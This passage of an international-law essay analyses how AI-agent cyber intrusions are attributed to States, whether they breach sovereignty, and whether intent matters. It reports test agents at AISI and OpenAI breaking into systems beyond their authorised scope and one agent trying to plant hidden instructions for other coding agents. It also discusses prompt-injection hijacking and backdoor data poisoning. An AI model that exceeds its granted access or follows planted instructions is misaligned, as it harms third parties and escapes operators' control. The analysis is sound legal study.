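- It was a contractor with public powers, so Article 5 applies.
- It was a private gang that officials told to attack these targets, so Article 8 applies.
- It was a private gang that received money and sold officials what it stole, in which case the campaign was probably not China's act.

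Some help with planning might satisfy *Tadić* in the last case, if the group were organised enough and if that test applied at all. Anthropic's published description does not establish which arrangement existed. It is also a company's finding, which cannot make a State legally responsible. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* mentions an AI-assisted attack, disclosed by Taiwan in August 2026, in which the suspects are described even more vaguely as "China-linked entities".

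The campaign was not an act of the United States either, even though an American company, Anthropic, made the model. Anthropic did not choose the targets or approve the group's use of it, and no US official directed the group.

### The American memorandum of August 2026

By contrast, the State's role is written down in a memorandum that President Trump signed on 12 August 2026. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) directs federal officials to create a programme under which private American companies conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. "Cyber surveillance operations" involve entering systems without the owner's permission and trying to remain undetected. "Cyber effects operations" manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or data. Just Security notes that nothing in the text excludes AI agents.

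A company must pass vetting and sign a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security. The contract may require the company to deposit at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks the terms. Two directors, one from each department, must review every proposed operation and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. The operations take place "on behalf of and under the supervision of the Federal Government".

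The case for attribution is very clear. Written approval and direction of each operation satisfy the "instructions" part of Article 8, and continuing supervision probably amounts to effective control. There is also a good argument under Article 5, since the companies would be doing law-enforcement work under a presidential directive and a government contract.

The drafters probably had domestic law in mind. The memorandum refers to section 1030 of the US criminal code, the main federal hacking offence, which exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity by government agencies. The companies can rely on that exemption only if they are working for the government. The wording that protects them under US law therefore also makes their acts abroad attributable to the United States.

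Attribution would be harder to decide if an operation went wrong. A company that discovers activity outside the approved limits must stop, limit the damage and immediately notify the programme's coordination centre. The memorandum's examples are the accidental targeting of an American, of a system in the United States, or of a system that an American controls. They do not include a foreign hospital, although the words "such as" could allow for one. The duty to stop helps to show that the government keeps control, but it only begins once the company discovers the problem, and an agent may have done all its damage by then. If the company was exercising governmental authority under Article 5, the conduct that caused the damage would still be attributed to the United States under Article 7. If Article 8 were the only basis, the United States could argue that the agent had gone beyond its instructions,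 and the outcome would depend on how closely officials had supervised it.

The memorandum also requires officials to assume that a foreign group is neither part of a foreign government nor wholly under its direction, unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This assumption guides the choice of targets but cannot change anyone's rights under international law. If a supposed gang turned out to be a military intelligence unit, the United States would have run an operation against an organ of another State. Even an operation against ordinary criminals may affect servers in a State that has done nothing wrong.

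The two directors cannot approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack. Ordinary operations under the programme should therefore fall below those thresholds. Much else depends on a classified annex and on operating procedures that the memorandum ordered within 60 days. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) argued that the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break" the effort.

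### When a company's accident becomes a State's act

On the facts the two companies have published, none of these rules makes the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face an act of the United States. OpenAI is not a US government organ. It was testing its own models, which is not a governmental function, and neither company's account mentions a public body directing the test. Neither a business licence nor a law regulating OpenAI's products makes the company's conduct an act of the State.

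A State can, however, become responsible afterwards. Article 11 makes private conduct the State's own if, and to the extent that, the State "acknowledges and adopts" it. Iran did this in the Tehran hostages case, when its leaders endorsed the occupation of the American embassy and decided to continue it. The adoption must be clear and come from the highest level of government. A State would not adopt a private intrusion merely because a minister called it useful or an agency quietly read the stolen files. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential restatement of the law on cyber operations by independent experts, suggests that a State may adopt a private operation by using its own cyber capabilities to protect the operation from attempts to stop it. On that view, a host State that blocked a victim's efforts to shut out a runaway agent might have adopted the agent's conduct.

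A contract's effect on attribution depends on what the contract is for. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to make their AI models and other tools available on classified systems. Buying a model does not make the seller's later accidents acts of the United States, but if a Pentagon unit runs the model itself, the agent's acts are acts of the United States under Article 4. Just Security also refers to reports in June that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. Any operation the NSA ran would be an act of the United States, whoever built or maintained the model.

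Attribution is less clear when a State and a company test agents together. If AISI had paid a contractor to run its July tests to a written plan, the contractor's launch of the tests would be British conduct because it followed instructions, but Britain could argue that the attack on the GitHub project went beyond them. If AISI had only given advice or funding for a company's own test, the test would normally be the company's conduct. If company engineers had joined a team over which AISI kept full authority, the team might count as an organ in fact. In a dispute, the decisive evidence would probably be practical details, such as who could start and stop a run and who decided what the agents could reach.

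| Who runs the agent | Rule | Are the agent's unsanctioned actions the State's acts? |
|---|---|---|
| A government body | Articles 4 and 7 | Yes, on the better view |
| A company using governmental powers | Articles 5 and 7 | Yes, if it was acting in its public role |
| A company that a State told to carry out an operation | Article 8 | Usually not, unless the State had effective control |
| A company testing a model that it also sells to the State | None | No |
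| A company whose test the State funds or advises on | None, without instructions, direction or control | No |
| A company whose intrusion the State later declares its own | Article 11 | Yes, as far as the State adopts them |

### Tool or organ?

The analysis so far treats an agent as a tool of whoever deploys it. Nuno Marques takes a similar view on International Law Blog. He argues that a State that chooses to develop, acquire or deploy an AI cyber capability is responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences, and cannot avoid responsibility by showing that many engineers and contractors worked on the system. The Lieber Institute's account of a November 2025 workshop on military AI and cyber operations also concludes that AI makes no qualitative difference to whether existing law applies, although some participants wanted to revisit the question as the technology develops.

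By contrast, Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that attribution depends on identifiable human intent, so defensive agents that block, reroute or deceive without a human decision put its basis in doubt. This fairly describes what diplomats have usually had in mind when discussing cyber operations, but it is less convincing as an account of the Articles. Attribution depends on whose organ acted under Article 4 and in what capacity it acted under Article 7. Neither article requires anyone to have intended the result, though intention may matter later, in deciding whether the State breached an obligation.

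Marques refers to foreseeable consequences, but Articles 4 and 7 do not make foreseeability a condition of attribution. If they did, Britain could argue that the worst actions of AISI's agents were not its own, because AISI has said that it did not anticipate the extent and severity of their behaviour. Foreseeability fits better in the later analysis of breach, or of whether the State's conduct caused the harm.

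A more radical approach would treat a highly autonomous system as if it were itself a State organ. Its main advantage is that Article 7 would apply directly when the system exceeded its authority, so nobody would need to identify the human act behind each intrusion. That could be useful if a ministry launched an agent that ran for months and chose its own targets long after the people who started it had moved on.

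But treating an AI agent as an organ of the State raises serious difficulties. The Commission's commentary assumes that human beings stand behind every act of a State. An unrecognised body usually qualifies as an organ through complete dependence on the State, and Chen and colleagues describe such a body as having no operational autonomy. The more independently a system worked, the less it would fit this category. Supporters could reply that the software depends entirely on the State for its existence and its computers. That is true, but a missile also depends entirely on the State, and that does not make it an organ. Lawyers would also need to decide how autonomous software must be to count as an organ, and a State could design its agents to stay just below that threshold.

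The two approaches could give different answers if someone hijacked an agent. For example, a ministry's agent might read hidden instructions on a web page and follow them, attacking a hospital in a third country. If the agent is a tool, there is a good case for attributing the attack to whoever wrote the instructions, and the ministry may be separately responsible for leaving the agent vulnerable to hijacking. If the agent is an organ, the attack looks like the ministry's own act, much as if an officer had fallen for a forged order. Marques would hold the ministry responsible if the method of manipulation was well known, and would excuse it only if the method was highly sophisticated or unprecedented.

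This is plausible, since one of AISI's agents tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's coding agents, which would have made those agents instruments of a British test. Treating software as a tool gives the more sensible answer in that case, because it traces the act to AISI rather than to the programmer whose assistant followed the instructions, and it doesn't require a new kind of State organ. The strongest reason to abandon this approach would be an agent that no person or body any longer directed or could stop, but even then a human would have decided to launch it.

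### Proving it

Most disputes would be about evidence long before they reached these finer points. The Articles do not deal with proof. In court, the party that alleges a fact generally has to prove it. Some writers would reverse the burden and make the State whose infrastructure was used to launch an operation prove that it was not responsible, because that State has better access to the facts. AI agents make this proposal more attractive, since the operator's logs may be the only full record of what an agent did. Chen and colleagues, two Chinese and two European lawyers, agree that reversing the burden is not current law.

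The place an operation came from is weak evidence that it was a State's act, because an attacker can take over a ministry's computer, just as OpenAI's agents took over a Modal customer's application. A UN group of government experts said in 2015 that an operation's origin in a State's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that State. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, as quoted by Malik and colleagues, says that an operation's launch from government systems is "usually insufficient evidence" for attribution.

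Investigators therefore look for several independent clues that support the same conclusion. For NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017, Malik and colleagues rely on the US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers. The indictment identified code reused from earlier Russian operations and infrastructure that overlapped with a 2016 intrusion into the World Anti-Doping Agency. Malik and colleagues rate the technical evidence in the Volt Typhoon case as weak because the hackers deliberately left few such traces. An agent that writes new code for each victim would probably leave even fewer, although the developer's records may make up for some of the missing evidence. Anthropic could see what the users of Claude typed during the 2025 campaign, but could not so easily see who, if anyone, had given those users their orders.

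International courts have used several standards of proof. The lowest is prima facie evidence, which is enough unless the other side rebuts it. Above that are the balance of probabilities, "clear and convincing" evidence, and a standard close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, such as genocide. For cyber operations, Chen and colleagues say the prevailing view is that a more severe response requires more certainty.

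There is less agreement on how much evidence is needed outside court. The European lawyers hold that no fixed standard applies, but that a State which retaliates against the wrong country may itself commit a wrongful act. The Chinese lawyers would first require the evidence to meet some threshold, though they accept that this threshold may be impossible to define. National positions are not much more precise. Germany asks for "a sufficient level of confidence" and Estonia for reasonable certainty, while Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify a lower standard. No State that has published a position accepts a legal duty to disclose its evidence when it publicly accuses another State, although Russia has said that States should not make such accusations without technical evidence.

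Most of these problems did not arise in the AISI incident because the operator published its own account. If an operator were less forthcoming, the affected State would be tempted to break into its servers and copy the logs. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court held that Britain's minesweeping in Albanian waters was unlawful but still relied on the evidence it produced. The European lawyers would similarly allow a State to base an attribution on unlawfully obtained evidence if the attribution is correct and the State answers for how it got the evidence. Their Chinese colleagues would in principle reject such evidence as contrary to good faith and would regard countermeasures based on it as unlawful.

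## Does entering a foreign network violate sovereignty?

Even if the affected State proves that an intruding agent's act was attributable to another State, it must still identify an obligation that the act broke. For a quiet intrusion, the obvious candidate is the duty to respect other States' sovereignty, which here means their exclusive authority over their own territory. Almost every server is on some State's territory, but governments disagree about how far the duty protects a machine that a foreign State accesses remotely and leaves in working order.

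Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a cyber operation can breach, or only a principle behind more specific rules, such as the bans on force and on coercive intervention. Those that accept it as a rule disagree about how much an operation has to do to break it.

From 2021 to 2025, a UN working group open to every member State discussed how international law applies to computer networks. Its members agreed that sovereignty "and the international norms and principles that flow from sovereignty" apply to what States do with these networks and to the equipment on their territory. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a chapter in the UN disarmament research institute's history of the group, shows that this wording leaves open whether sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right. At least a dozen States, among them Brazil, Estonia, Japan, Singapore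 and South Africa, told the group that it is. That view did not win consensus, and Israel urged caution about using the group's reports to resolve the debate. The group's final report in 2025 notes only that States expressed diverse views on the subject.

### Access as a breach in itself

The African Union takes the strictest position. Its Peace and Security Council issued a common position for the 55 member States in January 2024. According to the text in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, "any unauthorized access by a State" to computer infrastructure on another State's territory is unlawful. The African Union expressly rejects any requirement that the access cause a minimum level of harm. It also holds that a State may not enforce its law inside a foreign network, even against unlawful activity that comes from there and even if the enforcement causes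 no harm.

The African Union's stated reason is that a rule tolerating harmless intrusions would mostly benefit the few States able to carry them out. It borrows this argument from the International Court's judgment on Britain's minesweeping in the *Corfu Channel* case. The Court said that a right to intervene in that way would, "from the nature of things", be "reserved for the most powerful States". The Union also has a self-interested reason. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) points out that nearly all the Union's members are far more likely to be targets of such operations than to launch them. The article calls the Union's position "pure" sovereignty and the view that requires some harm "relative" sovereignty.

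*Corfu Channel* supports the African position in another way. The Court found that British ships violated Albania's sovereignty when they cleared the mines, even though they damaged nothing of Albania's. This raises the question of why a harmless visit by software would not also be a breach. The best answer is that the ships were physically in Albanian waters, whereas an agent sends signals from outside to machines built to exchange signals with strangers. That answer is strong for a public web page but much weaker for a server that requires a password.

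France's wording differs from the African Union's, although commentators usually group the two together. In a September 2019 defence ministry document, reproduced in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of France (2019)*, France treats as a breach of sovereignty both "any cyberattack" by a State against French digital systems and "any effects produced on French territory by digital means". France does not say "any access", and elsewhere in the document it says only that cyberattacks "may" violate sovereignty.

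Opinio Juris' *France’s Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019) interprets the French test as one of penetration, which depends on whether someone got into the system, regardless of what happened next. According to the article, this has some merit because it matches how most computer emergency teams, the Convention on Cybercrime and national hacking laws already treat breaches. Under this test, a victim could establish a breach from its access logs, without waiting to learn what the intruder did.

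France would very probably treat the theft of a file from behind a login as a breach of sovereignty, but it is less certain to treat every harmless entry as one. A low threshold has few drawbacks for France when it is the victim, because France judges the gravity of each breach case by case before deciding how to respond.

### Damage, lost function and the work of government

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* treats sovereignty as a rule, but entering a foreign network is not enough to violate it. Schmitt (2020), who edited the Manual, explains in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* that an operation can violate sovereignty through its effects on another State's territory or by interfering with the work of that State's government.

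A cyber operation's effects on a state's territory can violate its sovereignty whether a ministry or a company owns the computers. Physical damage or injury is enough, unless it is trivial. Schmitt describes the prevailing view as also covering at least a permanent loss of functionality, and he would add operations that force the victim to repair or replace equipment. His example is a 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which affected 35,000 computers and left the company needing new hard drives. The Manual's experts could not agree on whether an operation violates sovereignty if it changes or deletes data while the system keeps working.

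The other way a State can violate sovereignty is by obstructing or usurping another State's inherently governmental functions, even if it causes no harm. These are functions that only a State may perform or authorise, such as collecting taxes, holding elections and enforcing the law. A foreign State usurps such a function by performing it itself. For example, police usurp law enforcement when they remotely search a foreign server without consent.

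Japan is among the States that require some harm before entry into a foreign network violates sovereignty, according to Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law who chairs a study group for the country's defence ministry. Japan set out its position in the UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021). Kurosaki explains each State's position as a trade-off between protection against foreign intrusions and freedom to carry out its own. Japan's position lets it complain if an attack disables a power company and still enter foreign systems under its new "active cyberdefense" framework, which authorises officials to access and neutralise threatening computers remotely. Opinio Juris also lists Germany and New Zealand among the States that require some harm.

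Austria is harder to place. It published its position in April 2024, after a large cyberattack on its foreign ministry. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of Austria (2024)* uses the same two grounds for finding a violation as the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, but with a lower threshold. A temporary loss of critical infrastructure or of access to essential government services may be a violation. Espionage, including espionage against companies, "may also" violate sovereignty. Kurosaki treats this as an extension of the African and French approach, but "may" leaves Austria free to decide that a particular act of spying did not violate sovereignty.

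Austria gives the example of State A breaking into the communications of State B's foreign ministry to spy. When B finds out, it has to shut the whole system down and run a substitute during the clean-up. Austria calls this a violation of sovereignty. Because the example includes a shutdown, it doesn't show that entry alone would be enough, but it does show that the victim's own response can count as an effect of the intrusion. This matters a great deal in practice, since serious intrusions often end in this kind of clean-up. Oddly, though, if the shutdown is what makes the spying unlawful, then spying that goes undetected is lawful.

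### The British and American positions

The United Kingdom rejects the premise all these governments share, that sovereignty is itself a rule of international law. In 2018 its Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, accepted that sovereignty is fundamental to the international order but was not persuaded that it creates a specific rule against entering another State's networks. He said the government's position was that "there is no such rule as a matter of current international law". Britain repeated this view in 2021 and 2022. When NATO adopted a cyber doctrine in 2020 that treats sovereignty as a rule, Britain entered a reservation on that point.

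On this view, a State's intrusion into a foreign network is lawful unless it breaks some other rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention. Kurosaki links this position to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, whose quiet intrusions abroad would otherwise be open to challenge. He quotes a former director as saying that "stealth and ambiguity are key attributes of cyber operations". Kurosaki is inferring a motive, and Wright gave a legal reason. Whatever the motive, the position protects GCHQ, and it would also help Britain if another State complained about the AI Security Institute's tests.

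Schmitt considers the British view wrong. He argues that treaties, State practice and court decisions all support a rule of sovereignty, and in 2020 he knew of no other State that had publicly adopted the British position. *Corfu Channel* is the hardest decision for Britain to reconcile with its view, because the Court treated the violation of Albania's sovereignty as unlawful in itself. Britain could argue that a rule about warships does not automatically apply to data, but it would have to explain why the medium matters when governments generally insist that existing law applies online.

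In its 2021 position, the United States accepted that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances" but did not say that sovereignty is an independent rule. In 2020, the Pentagon's general counsel had expressed some sympathy with parts of the British view, according to Schmitt. Opinio Juris lists the United States among the supporters of relative sovereignty. Kurosaki's reading, that the United States has avoided committing itself, fits the wording better, since even Britain accepts that some cyber operations violate international law.

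Kurosaki again attributes this to operational freedom. As long as American capabilities lead the world, a rule against intrusion would constrain the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command more than it would protect American networks. If China caught up, this trade-off would shift.

Lahmann's *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace* is blunter. It calls the approach of the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance "cyber imperialism", and that of China, Russia and Iran "cyber-Westphalia", after the 1648 peace associated with the modern territorial State. These labels describe the politics better than the legal positions. New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes, yet Opinio Juris counts it among the States that accept that harmful intrusions violate sovereignty.

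### China, Russia and the newest positions

China has promoted "cyber sovereignty" since at least 2015, and in December 2021 it issued a paper on how the principle applies. In July 2026 it presented another at the first plenary meeting of the Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum that followed the working group. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) calls for States to respect each other's "digital sovereignty". There, the term mostly refers to a country's right to choose its own AI technologies and suppliers without pressure to take sides.

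The 2026 paper's position on hostile operations is narrower than its title suggests. It opposes cyber aggression and the sabotage of critical infrastructure, including energy, transport, finance and e-government, but does not mention espionage or unauthorised entry. An agent that entered a power company's network and copied its plans would not have sabotaged anything. China therefore cannot simply be assumed to share the African Union's position, even though both centre their arguments on sovereignty.

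Russia's Information Security Doctrine refers to protecting the country's "information sovereignty". At the UN, Russia has argued that existing law does not automatically apply to cyberspace and that States need a new binding treaty. Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela co-sponsored Russia's outline of such a treaty. Russia's argument is hard to reconcile with any claim that existing law already forbids every unauthorised entry, because such a rule would leave one less gap for a treaty to fill.

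Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published positions before the working group's final session in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. Thailand, which had already told the working group that sovereignty is a binding rule, affirmed that sovereignty applies in full to what States do in cyberspace. The European Union had adopted a common declaration in November 2024. By early 2026, 17 NATO allies had issued their own positions, according to a survey that ComplexDiscovery describes.

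Relatively few States have stated a position so far. The University of Exeter's *Influential resource on international cyber law updated for 2024* counted 39 national positions in the Cyber Law Toolkit's database, plus the African Union's, when the UN had 193 members. Many of the States that call sovereignty a rule have avoided saying precisely what would violate it. Schmitt found in 2020 that only France had explained its threshold in any detail, and thought that other States might hesitate to follow France for fear of outlawing their own operations.

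### Is spying lawful?

Copying is what an intelligence service most often wants from a foreign network, so much depends on whether international law permits espionage in peacetime.

The traditional view is that international law permits espionage, or at least does not forbid it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes this view, as do most scholars, on the grounds that international law has never regulated spying in the physical world and does not regulate it online either. Judging an operation by its effects leads to the same conclusion, because copying a file leaves the original in place. But espionage does not excuse everything done in the course of it. If an AI agent destroyed a server while searching it for documents, the damage would still violate sovereignty.

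The legal scholar Russell Buchan has argued the opposite in joint work with the 2024 Opinio Juris article's author. They hold that international law prohibits spying inside another State's territory, whether a person does it there or a program does it from abroad. If any unauthorised access is unlawful, as the African Union says, then nearly all espionage that involves breaking into computers is unlawful too. The Opinio Juris article therefore counts the Union's members as 55 more States that agree.

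Defenders of the traditional view argue that spying is too common among States to be illegal. Critics can reply that States spy in secret and deny it when caught, which would be odd if they were exercising a right. Kurosaki supports this reply with the International Court's reasoning in *Nicaragua* that States weaken a customary rule by openly claiming that their conduct is lawful, not simply by breaking the rule. China denied the theft of American personnel records in 2015, and Russia denied British and American accusations that its foreign intelligence service had broken into many networks through the software supplier SolarWinds. Both denied the facts and so avoided claiming a right to do such things.

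The reactions of victim states, however, suggest that they do not regard intrusion alone as a violation of international law. A former CIA chief called the theft of the personnel records honourable. He had already left office, so his words do not state the American legal position, but the United States has mostly responded to such operations with sanctions and indictments under its own law. A government that believed the intrusion itself violated international law would have good reason to say so.

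The African Union's statement makes it harder to claim that States generally accept espionage as lawful. But showing that States generally regard it as unlawful would require support from more of the governments that do most of the spying.

### One agent, four acts

Suppose that State A's intelligence service runs an agent to learn about a shipping company in State B. The agent does four things, and all the computers are in B:

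- It scans the company's server.
- It enters the server with a stolen password and copies a contract.
- It deletes customer records from the server.
- It enters the government's tax filing system to read the company's returns.

The table considers only sovereignty. Other international rules might apply, and B's criminal law certainly might.

| Act | African Union and France | *Tallinn Manual 2.0* and Japan | United Kingdom | United States |
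|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Scans the company's server | Uncertain; probably no breach | No breach, unless the scan disables something | No breach | No breach, almost certainly |
| (b) Enters and copies a file | Breach, though France's wording leaves some doubt | No breach; uncertain if the company has to shut the server down | No breach | Uncertain; probably no breach |
| (c) Deletes records | Breach | Uncertain; breach if a system permanently stops working | No breach | Uncertain |
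| (d) Enters the tax filing system | Breach, with the same doubt about France | Uncertain; breach if it obstructs tax collection | No breach | Uncertain |

It is unclear whether the scan violates sovereignty under the African position, because the text does not define "access". A server connected to the internet answers anyone who asks whether a service is running, and it is hard to describe such a request as access. Austria says that the mere passage of data through another State's equipment is no violation if it does not impair the equipment. A scan is directed at the server rather than passing through it, but it may also cause no impairment. Read literally, France's reference to "any effects" could cover the entry that the scan leaves in the server's log, though France is unlikely to have meant that.

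In the stolen contract example, for the African Union, the agent breaches State B's sovereignty as soon as it uses the password. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, there is no breach because the server is unaffected. If the company took its server offline for several days to look for backdoors, Austria's example suggests that the interruption would make the intrusion a breach, while the Manual's stricter emphasis on lasting loss suggests that it might not. The agent's purpose also matters. If State A's police had wanted the contract as evidence, the same copying would have usurped State B's law enforcement role and violated its sovereignty even under the Manual's test.

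Deleting customer records is the kind of act on which the Manual's experts disagreed. If the company restores the records from a backup within the hour, State A has a good argument that nothing lost its function. If the company's booking system cannot work without the records and there is no backup, State B's argument is much better. Cases in between depend on whether a temporary loss is enough. Austria would accept a temporary loss in some cases, but its example is critical infrastructure, which may or may not include a shipping company.

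Collecting taxes is one of Schmitt's standard examples of an inherently governmental function, so B has to prove interference with tax collection, but not damage to the filing system. An agent that reads one company's returns doesn't stop anyone from filing, so B would probably lose if it could show nothing more. If the agent changed a tax assessment or locked people out on the day of the deadline, B would have a strong case. The outcome is uncertain if the tax authority itself closes the system to investigate.

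The location of the tax system could make this harder still. Schmitt finds it unsettled whether an operation against Estonian government data held in a Luxembourg data centre would violate Estonia's sovereignty by interfering with its government's work. If B rented its tax servers in State C, B might therefore have no claim under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, and C could complain only about effects on its territory. The African Union would treat the agent's entry into a machine in C as a breach of C's sovereignty. It also accepts that B might have a claim if systems on B's territory malfunctioned.

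The entries in the British column are all the same because Britain recognises no rule of sovereignty that any of these acts could break. Deleting records or disrupting tax collection could still be a prohibited intervention if State A did it to coerce State B. The American column is mostly a guess, based on statements that the US government drafted to avoid giving an answer.

### Does autonomy change the answer?

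Schmitt argues that whether an operation violates territorial sovereignty depends on the nature of its effect, and that it makes no legal difference whether a person or an autonomous system caused that effect. A person still decided to use the system, and in his view a violation of sovereignty does not require intent. Autonomy makes the consequences harder to foresee, and so makes the rules harder to apply with confidence, but he calls these difficulties "dilemmas of fact, not law".

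*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024), a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, agrees that autonomous capabilities are tools and raise no new legal issues of their own. But Haataja gives more weight to the danger that they will accidentally break the law, especially when they use AI. He is less concerned about offensive operations, because their effects are generally known in advance and designers can keep them within the law.

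The incidents of 2026 undermine that last assumption, because agents reached companies that no person had chosen as targets. If a State's intelligence service had been running those agents, it could not have known in advance which countries they would reach.

Schmitt's conclusion about the law still holds, since none of the positions depends on who or what typed the commands. But autonomy affects how easily an operator can obey each version of the rule. Under the African position, an agent has to recognise when it lacks permission to enter. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, it has to predict whether deleting a table will disable some other program, or recognise that an unlabelled server handles a country's tax returns. Those judgements are harder, and the agent may have to make them without a lawyer's supervision. The stricter African rule is easier to follow in this respect, but adopting it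 would mean giving up the freedom to spy that many governments want to keep.

### Do AI assets favour the stricter rule?

Kurosaki argues that AI is changing what States want from the law. Governments increasingly treat AI systems as national assets. Britain's AI plan describes AI computing infrastructure as "critical strategic assets". The Biden administration imposed the first American export control on the weights of advanced models, the numbers a model learns in training. By January 2026, there were nearly 130 national projects in more than 50 countries to build AI capabilities free of foreign control.

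The effects-based test works poorly for two kinds of attack that particularly threaten these assets. The first is theft. A spy who copies a model's weights leaves the original running normally, so there is no damage or loss of functionality. But the thief now has the model, can remove its safeguards, and will never have to give it back. Kurosaki considers this worse than the loss of the American personnel files, which revealed information about the government but did not transfer a capability.

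The other is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. Kurosaki cites research in which $60 would have been enough to poison parts of the datasets behind major models. A poisoned model may behave normally until a particular trigger appears, perhaps years later. A supporter of the effects-based test could argue that the model was impaired from the start, but would struggle to prove it before the trigger appeared. If the unauthorised entry is itself the violation, the affected State can object, and consider countermeasures, as soon as it discovers the intruder.

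So the United States and Britain now have a reason to want the rule they have resisted. Kurosaki argues that the US legal position is in tension with US AI policy, though not that the United States must adopt the rule. He goes further in saying that it is increasingly difficult to see the African and French position as anything other than "the emerging customary rule".

A good reason for States to change their minds is not enough to establish that claim, because a customary rule requires a general and consistent practice among States and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires the practice. Kurosaki accepts that counting States is not enough, and that the practice of those with the most at stake matters particularly.

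The statements of belief are weaker than they first appear. The African Union's is clear and carries weight, but the Union says its views may evolve and encourages its members to issue their own statements. France's statement refers to cyberattacks, and Austria's says only that there "may" be a violation. Before the African Union's statement, Opinio Juris counted only France, Iran and Switzerland in the strict camp. The UN working group did not reach consensus even on the more modest proposition that sovereignty is a rule.

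AI policies add little to this. An export control restricts what sellers may send abroad, but doesn't address whether a foreign spy breaks international law by stealing the same thing. The United States also rescinded its control on model weights in May 2025. It and 23 other countries have signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access", but a State can want to prevent something without believing that it is already unlawful. Kurosaki himself says that domestic legislation is not *opinio juris*, though he suggests that the reasons States give for such laws may in future count as evidence of it.

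State practice is the bigger problem, because the *Nicaragua* argument can be used to explain away only secret intrusions that governments deny. Japan's framework openly authorises its officials to enter foreign computers. Two weeks after Kurosaki's article appeared, President Trump signed the memorandum that publicly provides for intrusions into foreign criminals' systems. Neither government has said that all such intrusions are lawful, and each might try to justify particular operations on other grounds. But publicly authorising intrusions comes much closer to claiming a right to carry them out than denying them does.

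AI may also give States more reason to keep the rule loose. Agents that could steal a rival's model are useful to a State's own spies, and a government that expects to be good at such theft may prefer being free to do it over being protected from it. The evidence so far supports a narrower conclusion than Kurosaki's: a growing number of States accept that sovereignty is a rule, but customary law does not yet treat entry alone as a violation. If the United States or the United Kingdom protested that the theft of a model's weights was unlawful because of the entry itself, that would be much better evidence of change than another plan to protect AI.

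## Does it matter that no one intended the intrusion?

The operators of the AI agents that broke into real companies in 2026 had not intended them to enter those companies' networks. A State whose agents did the same would certainly say that it had not intended the intrusion, and the affected State would want to know whether lack of intent is a legal defence.

Under the Articles on State Responsibility, whether intent matters depends on the particular obligation. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) explains that Roberto Ago, the lawyer who established the Articles' basic structure, insisted on separating the rules about responsibility from the rules that place obligations on States.

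A State breaches some obligations only if it is at fault. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group, so a State cannot commit it by accident. Where a rule has no such mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention", according to the International Law Commission's commentary, which Haataja quotes. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (Buchan, 2026) calls responsibility "subjective" if it depends on intention, negligence or some other fault, and "objective" if it does not. Sovereignty and non-intervention are customary rules with no agreed text, so lawyers must work out whether either one implies a mental element.

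### Sovereignty

Most lawyers who treat sovereignty as a binding rule think a State can violate it by accident. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts agreed that if an operation's effects violate sovereignty, it doesn't matter whether the State intended them. In Schmitt's example, a State uses an autonomous program to map a foreign computer system, and the program unexpectedly damages it. He thinks the mapping alone would generally be lawful espionage, but the damage could violate sovereignty.

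Schmitt rejects lack of intent as a defence mainly because the victim would then have to pay for the other State's mistake, since a State owes reparation only for a wrongful act. He adds that the less control a State keeps over an operation, the more sensible it is to make that State bear the risk. This is a strong argument for holding a government responsible when it launches an agent and lets it decide how to proceed.

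The African Union's rule against "any unauthorized access" leads to the same result more directly, because access without permission is unauthorised even if the intruder meant well.

There is also a serious case for excusing some unintended intrusions. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, whom Schmitt discusses, notes that human rights law and the law of armed conflict can excuse an honest and reasonable mistake, and perhaps the law of sovereignty should too. Suppose State A takes a lawful countermeasure against State B, and the operation spills over and permanently disables machines in State C. If A had good reason to think this would not happen, it seems harsh to call A a wrongdoer.

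Holding a state responsible for an unintended intrusion seems harsher still if access alone is a breach. A ministry's agent that followed a mislabelled link into a restricted foreign database would put its government in breach before anyone noticed. In *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a speech she gave as Britain's Attorney General, Braverman (2022) wanted to protect the legitimate everyday activity that crosses borders "millions of times a second". Schmitt would still hold State A responsible to State C, but he accepts that the law on mistakes is unsettled.

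As a compromise, Buchan, who is writing about force, would hold States responsible without fault, but only for harm that their conduct caused in the legal sense. For him, causation depends partly on whether a reasonable State would have foreseen the harm. Marques similarly considers harm from an AI system's predictable behaviour foreseeable if a State deployed the system without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision. Schmitt is stricter and thinks a State can commit a breach even if the consequences were "unforeseen and unforeseeable".

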